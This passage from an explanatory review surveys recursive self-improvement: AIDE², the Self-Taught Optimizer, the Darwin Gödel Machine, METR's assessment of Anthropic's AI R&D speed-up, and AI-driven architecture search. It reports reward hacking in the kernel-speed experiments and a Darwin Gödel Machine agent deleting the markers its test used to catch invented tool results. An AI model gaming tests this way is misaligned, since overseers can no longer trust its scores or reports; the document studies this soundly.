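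### Did the gains carry over?

Because a rising grade could mean only that AIDE² had adapted to its own tasks, Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the version from step 47 and the final version from step 85 on four benchmarks not used in the run. The final version matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, but the version from step 47 beat the final version on two.

The most interesting of the four tasks was to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, because no task in the run resembled it. The two evolved versions each found the same family of numerical changes in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This is good evidence that the evolved versions search more reliably, although it comes from a single task.

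Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked the agents to write faster kernels, the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then checked how much of the speed-up survived in real training runs. By this measure, the starting agent hacked its reward in 55% of cases, the version from step 47 in 39% and the final version in 32%. The production agent did so in 39%.

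There were only 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from about 21 cases to 12, and the lead over the production agent is three cases. The grade didn't directly reward this change, but it depended on private data, which favors agents whose solutions hold up outside the public test. One of the accepted rewrites also adds a reminder to every coding prompt that a hidden test will follow. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites caused the fall.

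### Was it recursive?

The models stayed the same throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner one. On the scale used here, AIDE² made a change of degree 1, which means a new harness around an existing model.

The outer agent also stayed the same, since Weco's production agent proposed all 99 rewrites. In Liu and colleagues' formula, X improved while the improver I stayed fixed. The main run therefore shows a human-built agent producing a better agent, but not that better agent producing a still better one.

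The best evidence on whether AIDE² got better at improving agents comes from a separate experiment that Srikanth and colleagues call an ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Both started from the same inner agent and ran for 50 steps, three times each. Their average final grades were almost the same, at 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to separate skill from luck. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

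### Two forerunners

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, reached the recursive step sooner because it was simple. It starts with a short program, the seed improver, that takes some code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs and used the highest-scoring one to run the next round, so the improver itself changed.

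The average result on the main test problem rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. An improver that GPT-4 had rewritten also beat the seed improver on five other tasks without further changes. The new improvers used search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which programmers have known for decades and which were presumably in GPT-4's training data. Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

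The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent studies records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to produce a child. The child attempts programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Because the archive keeps weaker agents, later rounds can return to a line that looked unpromising at first. This partly addresses Hall's worry about copies that all share one bias.

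Over 80 rounds, the agents' best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. One agent, whose task was to stop inventing the results of tools it had never run, cheated its way to a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

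The Darwin Gödel Machine uses programming scores to stand in for skill at self-improvement. This is reasonable up to a point, because an agent edits itself by programming, but self-improvement also involves deciding what to build next, which is a different skill. AIDE² scores agents on AI research tasks, which are closer to the work of self-improvement.

Both forerunners also made changes of degree 1. All three systems improved the code around a fixed model, and that model probably limits how far they can improve. The loop that worked with GPT-4 made the improver worse on average with GPT-3.5, and a harness can't give a model mathematical knowledge it lacks. The systems resemble Yampolskiy's supercompiler, though their stock of techniques, also fixed, is much larger.

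Nearly all self-editing agents have changed only their harness, but some other self-improving language models change their weights. Liu and colleagues survey this work, which mostly leaves the harness alone. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. In Absolute Zero, a model also invents the problems, and a computer checks the answers by running code. These are changes of degree 2, because the network design stays the same and people wrote the training procedure. Some recent systems adapt weights and harness together, and others search for new network designs, which the next section covers.

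### An audit of the evidence

By autumn 2026 there were too many claims of recursive self-improvement to check by reading a few well-known papers. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 173 papers with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, 106 of which had appeared since 1 September 2026. They coded the full text of the 114 that ran and tested an improvement loop, and 90 of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

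Of the 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and independently tested the results. Twenty-six claimed that the improvement procedure itself had improved, and 23 of those reported a related comparison. Only four ran an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting points with the same budget.

These percentages may make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant did the first round of coding. A human then independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. In the human-coded sample, the 60% falls to 45% and the 22% to 14%.

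Chen, Zhu and Zheng also explain why a better final system is weak evidence about the loop that produced it. Suppose none of the proposals is any better than the original, and each gets a noisy score. A loop that accepts every new high score will still accept some of them. With N proposals and independent errors, the expected number is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1)

which comes to 4.2 for 99 proposals. The loop would also report an improvement of about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

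AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four. A loop that made no real improvements could easily have accepted that many by chance, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would explain the whole rise in the grade. Real loops don't match these assumptions exactly, because errors on shared tasks tend to be correlated, which makes lucky records rarer, but the counts alone are still weak evidence. The case for AIDE² rests on its results on the four outside benchmarks, where lucky selection couldn't have raised the scores.

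Biased judges cause a different problem. If a language model judges the proposals and is biased toward long, confident answers, the loop will produce longer and more confident answers. Testing the result on new tasks won't reveal this if the final judge has the same bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the hidden accuracy stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same errors.

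The third difficulty, which concerns recursion itself, is that the system and the improver change together in an ordinary run, so nobody sees how the old improver would have done with the new system. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, though the two are equally good. A better improver can also look worse if it works on a system that has little left to gain. Longer runs don't help, because they only add more pairs in which both the system and the improver have changed.

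The solution is a swap test, which starts the old and new improvers from the same system with the same budget and uses independent tests to compare what they produce. The ignition test of AIDE² is an example. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a different control, a run in which the agent that wrote the edits never changed, and the full system did better than that control. This shows that letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but it doesn't directly compare an early improver with a late one, because the two runs soon reached different systems.

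The table gives the evidence that Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for at each level of ambition.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | A gain on unused tasks, with an independent judge and equal budgets |
| Gains accumulate | An independent test after each accepted round |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full reruns, with independent tests of the results |
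| The improver got better | A swap test from the same starting point with the same budget |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated swap tests in which the advantage grows, with the total cost reported |

A system can be very useful without reaching the lower rows. But only the last row matters for an intelligence explosion, and none of the three agents described above has come close to reaching it.

### The looser loop inside companies

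AI companies run a much larger self-improvement loop that includes people. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

Counting research work would be a better measure than counting lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such a measure, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company calculated it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 kinds of task at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate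 copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. In September OpenAI described much the same stage, with models completing well-defined research tasks of a few days while people set the priorities, but it gave no comparable percentage.

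The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss, but the exact level is less certain because Claude rated Claude's contribution. This is the shared-judge problem again, and a model that overestimates its own part would inflate the index. The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% is mostly routine tasks, progress may still depend on the remaining work.

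### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people there and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

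METR compared how fast Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

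The figure depends heavily on which models are compared, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models, however, strengthen the evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

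Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR nonetheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

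Anthropic was slightly more conservative in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the figure might plausibly exceed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

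### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls the number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much more research labor this would require. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress grows with the square root of research labor, so labor has to increase four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers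 use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that is separate from the compute for the final training runs. Tadepalli uses a model in which

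software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times the labor with the same compute gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. When Tadepalli counts the extra research compute as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, then AI did cause the acceleration in one sense. But a loop that needs ever more chips to keep going can't speed up on software alone, so Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for judging the prospects of an intelligence explosion.

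Neither estimate is a swap test. Anthropic's models, code, staff and computing power all changed together between 2024 and 2026, so a rising curve can't show that the improver got better. A company could run the test by giving last year's Claude and this year's Claude the same code, supervisors and computing power, then comparing the models they produce. This would be expensive, but less so with small models.

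The public evidence suggests that this loop produces successors of degree 2. Claude's successors have been further Claude models, and Anthropic says every current frontier model is a Transformer. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic removed the details of algorithmic progress, among other things, so outsiders can't tell how deep the recent changes go.

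### Can a language model improve without outside help?

Hector Zenil argued in January 2026 that language models can't improve themselves without an outside change to their design. In the current version of the argument, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start with a model that trains its successor on its own output. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to texts, and R those of the successor. The successor's expected loss is

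H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Here H(Q) is the randomness of the old model's output, which the successor can't affect. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the old model, and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The training loss is therefore lowest when R equals Q, which means the successor's output matches the old model's exactly.

A student model that copies its teacher imperfectly can be worse than the teacher. If each generation learns only from a sample of N outputs from the previous one, then in a simple mathematical model the expected diversity shrinks by a fraction 1/N each time, because rare outputs are sometimes missing from the sample and then never return. With 1,000 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

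Outside data can prevent this. If a share α(t) of the training data in round t comes from the real world, that round multiplies the gap between the model and the world by 1 − α(t). The share can fall toward zero and still close the gap if it falls slowly enough. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap shrinks to zero, but with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original gap remains. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that every generation needs some minimum share of outside data.

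Some researchers think that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models on sequences from a known class of short programs, and all of them fell short of the standard that such a predictor should meet. They conclude that more computation improves a model's fit to its training objective but can't change how it draws inferences, which would take an outside change to its settings or architecture. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest systems, and Zenil and colleagues themselves regard Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as more than purely statistical language models.

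The argument about self-training doesn't apply to agents that edit code and run experiments, because its result that R equals Q holds only when imitation is the sole goal. AIDE² instead runs each rewrite and keeps it if the score on private data goes up. Zenil and colleagues accept this kind of exception, giving as examples a Go program that learns from its own games under fixed rules and a theorem prover whose proofs go through a checker. In both cases the human share of the data can approach zero, because the rules or the checker, rather than the model, determine what counts as success.

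The argument about architecture doesn't rule out self-improvement by such agents either, because "outside" need not mean human. An agent that edits a training script and starts a new run is changing the successor's design from outside the network being trained, even if the agent runs on a copy of the old network. AIDE² and its predecessors never did this to their own models, but cost and the choice of experiment are enough to explain that without a law of information.

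The part of Zenil's argument that still holds concerns the tests. People wrote the tasks and scoring rules for AIDE², and an open-ended loop would eventually have to improve those too. AIDE² did so in one case, when its final agent patched a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. That repair was legitimate, but an agent that can edit its scoring script could also corrupt it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed when it deleted the markers. If the tests change along with the system, scores from different rounds also can't be compared unless some fixed outside standard remains.

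Fixed tests also affect what the successors look like. AIDE² graded each rewrite on small tasks with a small budget, which favors changes that help immediately. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a loop limited to small trials might not have switched to it.

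## Can AI systems discover new architectures, or only tune existing ones?

AI systems have discovered new network designs, but so far these have been variations on types of layer that people had already invented. Some beat good human designs in models with about a billion weights. No developer has reported using one of these designs in a frontier model. The machine-made improvements known to have been used in frontier models are smaller, such as a new mathematical function or a faster way to multiply matrices.

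### How architecture search works

An automated architecture search needs a space of possible designs, a rule for choosing which one to try next, and a score for each design it tries. The score usually comes from training a small network for a short time.

A search can only find architectures within its search space. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents AIRA-Compose, a system from Meta that builds networks from attention layers, Mamba layers and multilayer perceptrons. There are 3^16, or about 43 million, ways to arrange these three kinds of layer in a 16-layer network. Even a perfect search through all of them would never produce a fourth kind. Similarly, a search in 2016 that could only rearrange LSTM layers would never have found the Transformer.

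Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started modern neural architecture search in 2016. They used a neural network to design image classifiers layer by layer, and rewarded it when a classifier did well. After training 12,800 classifiers, on up to 800 graphics chips at once, they had one with an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, roughly matching the best human designs. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking at random from similar sets of possible designs worked about as well as some of the leading search methods, which suggests that the people who defined those sets had already done much of the designing.

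In "The Evolved Transformer", also from 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Le started from the Transformer, evolved variants of it, and stopped training the weak ones early to save computation for the rest. The best variant added convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens, to the attention layers. It matched the translation quality of the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and Google used it in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. But its lead over the Transformer was largest in the smallest models, and later large models went back to simpler designs.

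A more lasting result came in 2017, when Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched through combinations of simple operations for a better activation function, the fixed curve that a network applies to each number between matrix multiplications. They found Swish, which multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Other researchers had proposed the same function a year earlier. Meta's Llama models and many others use a layer built on it.

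AutoML-Zero (2020), by Esteban Real, Liang, So and Le, searched a space with almost no human design in it. It evolved whole learning programs from empty ones, using about 65 basic mathematical operations. Good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10^12, even for trivial tasks, but the search still reinvented small neural networks and gradient descent, then added refinements such as averaging the weights over time. At sorting simple images into two classes, its best program scored 84.1%, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search could in principle have produced a change of degree 4, because it left the learning method open, but the method it found was gradient descent, which people already used.

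### Language models as designers

Much of the recent work on architecture search with language models has concentrated on linear attention, a cheaper substitute for ordinary attention. Instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, a linear attention layer keeps a matrix S of fixed size as its memory. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, roughly a label and the content to file under it. DeltaNet, a human design, updates the memory by

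S(new) = S + b · (v − S·k) · kᵀ

where S·k is what the memory currently returns for that key, kᵀ is the key written as a row, and b sets the strength of the correction. The layer therefore stores only the part of the value that it would have got wrong.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ASI-Arch that tries to improve on DeltaNet. One language model reads the results of earlier experiments, along with notes on about 100 human-written papers, then writes the code for a new layer. Other models debug the code and analyse the results. Each design's score gives equal weight to the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

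ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of the candidates at 340 million weights and the top five at 1.3 billion. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, both designed by humans.

That lead of 0.97 points is nearly three times Mamba2's, but most of it comes from tests used to guide the search. The best design led by 1.52 points on those eight tests and by 0.25 on the six new ones. In training, the five finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and needed roughly 40% to 100% more memory. If DeltaNet had trained for as long as they did, some of the lead might have disappeared.

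Xu and colleagues had a language model classify every component by where the idea came from. It attributed about 52% to the human papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thinking. In the 105 best designs, the share from original thinking was only 6.6%, and most of these designs combined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. The system did learn something general, though, because when it condensed its findings into design rules and applied them to three other families of network, all three improved, by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

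*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, reports the same architecture search alongside searches for better data cleaning and better RL algorithms. The improved data cleaning raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and the best RL algorithm beat GRPO, a common choice, by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has also used language models to write new loss functions, including one that spreads work more evenly across a mixture of experts. These are changes of degree 2, because the models still learn by text prediction and RL. Sakana AI lists agents that rewrite their own underlying architecture as a later phase of its programme.

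*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled search so far. Sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each briefed in a different field, took turns proposing changes to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a recent human-designed refinement of DeltaNet. All candidates received the same amount of training computation, and none could take more than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. In 80 rounds, the team trained and scored 63 candidates, each with about 150 million weights.

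The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector c to the matrix memory. The two together predict a token's value, with an error of

e = v − (c + S·k)

The layer first uses this error to correct the vector c, then fits the matrix S to the remaining error. Information that helps with every query goes into c, so S can store details that depend on the key. Four agents contributed to this design. The first added c, building on an earlier human paper, and the second worked out what c should represent. The third, briefed on adaptive filtering, a branch of signal processing, rescaled the correction. The next version updated S before c and got worse at retrieving information, so the fourth agent reversed the order.

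With 1.3 billion weights, the new layer beat GDN2 and two other human designs in every category tested. For example, it scored 54.5% on common-sense questions, against 52.7% for GDN2. This is a real discovery and a change of degree 3, but it is narrow because the search kept the network's depth and width, the feed-forward layers, the optimizer, the data and the text-prediction objective fixed.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the search without the specialist briefings. The team without briefings found its best design at round 22 and made no further progress, achieving about half the full team's improvement. Each version ran only once, but the result fits Hall's argument for a community of differing researchers.

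Language models can add to a search that people have already set up well, but in Meta's work a good part of the gain seems to have been available without them. *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design* (2026), a summary of that work, reports that 11 agents had 24 hours to search with networks of a few million weights, and that the researchers then scaled the best designs up to 3 billion. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* gives accuracy gains at 1 billion weights of 2.4% for the best pure Transformer and 3.8% for the best hybrid with Mamba layers, both over Meta's Llama 3.2. The agents' designs also beat those from *Composer* (Acun, 2026), but that earlier search framework had already gained about 2% over Llama 3.2.

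*An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison between a language model and a set of fixed rules, which directed otherwise identical searches for networks that solve equations in physics. Their designs were equally accurate on all five problems, but the language model mixed more kinds of component. On a fluid-flow problem, its networks needed 2.2 million weights, compared with 5.6 million for those from the fixed rules.

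People may not have to define the search space for much longer. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has a language model design a starting network and the search space around it, then runs a conventional search inside that space. The model takes over the step that mattered most in the older work, although its choices of what to include are still based on human papers.

### What has reached frontier models

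AlphaEvolve, a Google agent built on the Gemini models, improves programs by generating variants and keeping those that score well. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This sped up one of Gemini's routines by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the routine took up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent's algorithms as deployed across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. These gains directly help Google build the next Gemini, but they don't register on the four-degree scale because they make the same network run faster without changing its architecture.

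In March 2026 a much simpler system attracted more attention. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had an agent run about 700 experiments in two days on the training code of a small language model. Schmid explains the method, called autoresearch, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent edits a single training file, runs a short training job, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. It can't change the data preparation or the test, so the results stay comparable.

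The agent kept about 20 changes, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One of them restored a multiplier that Karpathy had left out of the attention layers. The agent worked on a 12-layer network, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026) reports that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. An 11% saving on code that an expert had already tuned is useful, but the changes are mostly tuning of degree 2. The project had also been improving quickly by other means. At the end of January, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy put the time at 3.04 hours and the cost at about $73.

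| Search | Largest test | Gain | Degree of change | Use in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1.3 billion weights | 0.97 points over DeltaNet | 3 | None reported |
| AIRA-Compose | 3 billion weights | 2.4% to 3.8% over Llama 3.2, at 1 billion weights | 2 to 3 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra team | 1.3 billion weights | 1.9 points over GDN2 on common-sense questions | 3 | None reported |
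| AlphaEvolve | Gemini | 1% less training time | None (same network) | Yes, in training Gemini |
| Autoresearch | 24-layer network | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | 2 | None reported |

"None reported" is weak evidence, because frontier companies publish few details of their designs.

### How much better are the Transformer's neighbours?

All these searches would struggle to find large gains if the Transformer were already close to the best design of its kind. *Can Transformers Really Do It All* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small change. A standard Transformer applies two important fixed functions, the GELU activation function and the softmax, which turns attention's comparisons into shares that add up to one. The researchers replaced both with adjustable curves made of short straight segments, so that training could choose their shape.

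Training ran in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained the weights on one part of the data and the curves on a separate, held-out part. Several networks with different random starts shared the same curves, which stopped the curves from adapting to the quirks of one set of weights. In the second stage, the researchers froze the curves and trained a new network from scratch, on the same kind of data or a different kind.

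On small algorithmic tasks, networks with the new curves learned four-digit addition two to three times as fast as the standard Transformer, and they succeeded reliably on some tasks where its results had depended on its random initialization. But the curves rarely helped with tasks other than the one they came from, and many did worse on those than the standard functions.

The results for language showed the opposite pattern. On a collection of children's stories, the best designs changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 points, depending on the size of the network, and their lead shrank during training. The new curves did carry over between different kinds of English text, and even between English and computer code. Learned replacements for the softmax barely matched the original, so most of the benefit came from the activation function.

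So small changes can improve the Transformer, which helps explain why agents keep finding better variants. For language, though, variants close to it are only slightly better, and the large improvements found here came with a loss of the generality that made it useful. The networks in this experiment were tiny, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might vanish with more data. Their search also covered only curves, so it couldn't have found a new kind of layer.

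### Why small trials mislead

A search can run hundreds of trials only if each one is tiny. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token. ASI-Arch's first trials each trained a model with 20 million weights on a billion tokens, which takes about 10^17 operations. Its final tests used a thousand times as much computation, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took over two thousand times as much as those final tests. A design that wins a first trial therefore has to keep its advantage through a more than millionfold increase in computation just to reach the scale of a frontier model from 2020.

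The winning layer in the GPT-6 Astra team's search was a better design than GDN2 at both small and large sizes, but the small trial was a poor guide to what it would be better at in a larger model. During the search, the layer raised a quick measure of retrieval from 28.9% to 50.0%. In the full retrieval test, it led GDN2 by 4 points at the same size and by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion weights. On common-sense questions, it was slightly behind GDN2 at the small size and 1.9 points ahead at the large one.

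The choice of score has a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winner was much better at predicting the last words of passages from novels, but worse at common-sense questions and retrieval. Autoresearch also uses text prediction as its only score.

Worse, a search that keeps only the winners of small trials can discard a design that would have won at scale. Suppose an old design has a loss of 4.0 in the trial, and its loss falls by 5% with every tenfold increase in computation. A new design starts at 4.1, but its loss falls by 7% each time. The old design still leads narrowly at ten times the computation. At a hundred times, the new design has the lower loss, 3.55 compared with 3.61, and at 100,000 times its loss is about 8% lower than the old design's.

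One remedy is to train each candidate at several sizes and compare how fast the candidates improve with scale. AIRA did this for its finalists, and one of its Transformers improved 54% faster than Llama 3.2. But training each candidate several times takes more compute, so the search can try fewer of them.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that worked on image classifiers for ten weeks, over about 100 experiments. Some of its early results reversed at a larger scale. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points at first, but raised it by 0.77 points on a harder dataset with a network about four times as large. The effects of two other settings also reversed. The agent carried its old choices over to the new scale and began rechecking them only after the researchers told it to.

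### Can a language model have a new idea?

Sceptics doubt that better testing would be enough. They argue that language models recombine ideas from their training data, whereas a new paradigm requires an idea that isn't there. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but thinks it may not need to, since most progress is incremental. On this view, a self-improvement loop could run on changes of degree 1 and 2, though more slowly than if the models could also invent new paradigms.

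The image-classifier study gives the sceptics some support. About 80% of the accuracy the agent gained on its first dataset came from one early change, adding feed-forward layers, which every standard Transformer has. Safdar and Saadeldin describe the agent as a well-read research assistant that picks ideas from the literature and adapts them. Late in the project, the agent wrote in its log that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then it proposed another small change to the current design.

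But the researchers attribute most of this caution to the rules they had set. The agent had to discard any change that didn't immediately improve the score, so it could never accept a temporary loss to reach a larger gain. When they gave it access to the literature and encouraged it to change the code, the share of its proposals that altered more than settings rose from 5% to 76%. This was a single agent on a single problem, but it shows that cautious results aren't necessarily due to the model.

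Calling a design a "recombination" is also a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the Transformer combined existing parts too. Translation networks had used attention since 2014, alongside a recurrent network that read the text in order. The Transformer's new idea was to remove the recurrent network and rely on attention.

Mathematics has since provided much stronger evidence that AI can invent. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that for any small ε there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than a share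 ε. This implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

When Clark wrote, the best examples he could find were much more modest. In one, about 700 attempts on problems posed by Paul Erdős produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians involved considered only one of them interesting. The October proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange existing human ideas. A construction in a proof is also quite similar to a network design, since someone has to imagine it before anyone can test its properties.

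The ability to recognise a good idea carries over less well from mathematics to network design. In mathematics, people had written down exactly what the AI had to prove, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a complete formal proof without an experiment. Nobody can write down in advance what the next great network design must satisfy, beyond "works better at scale". The only known way to find out whether a design does is to train a model that uses it, and the result can depend on the data, the scoring measure and the size of the model. So an AI could be as inventive in network design as in mathematics and still make slower progress, because each idea takes much longer to judge.

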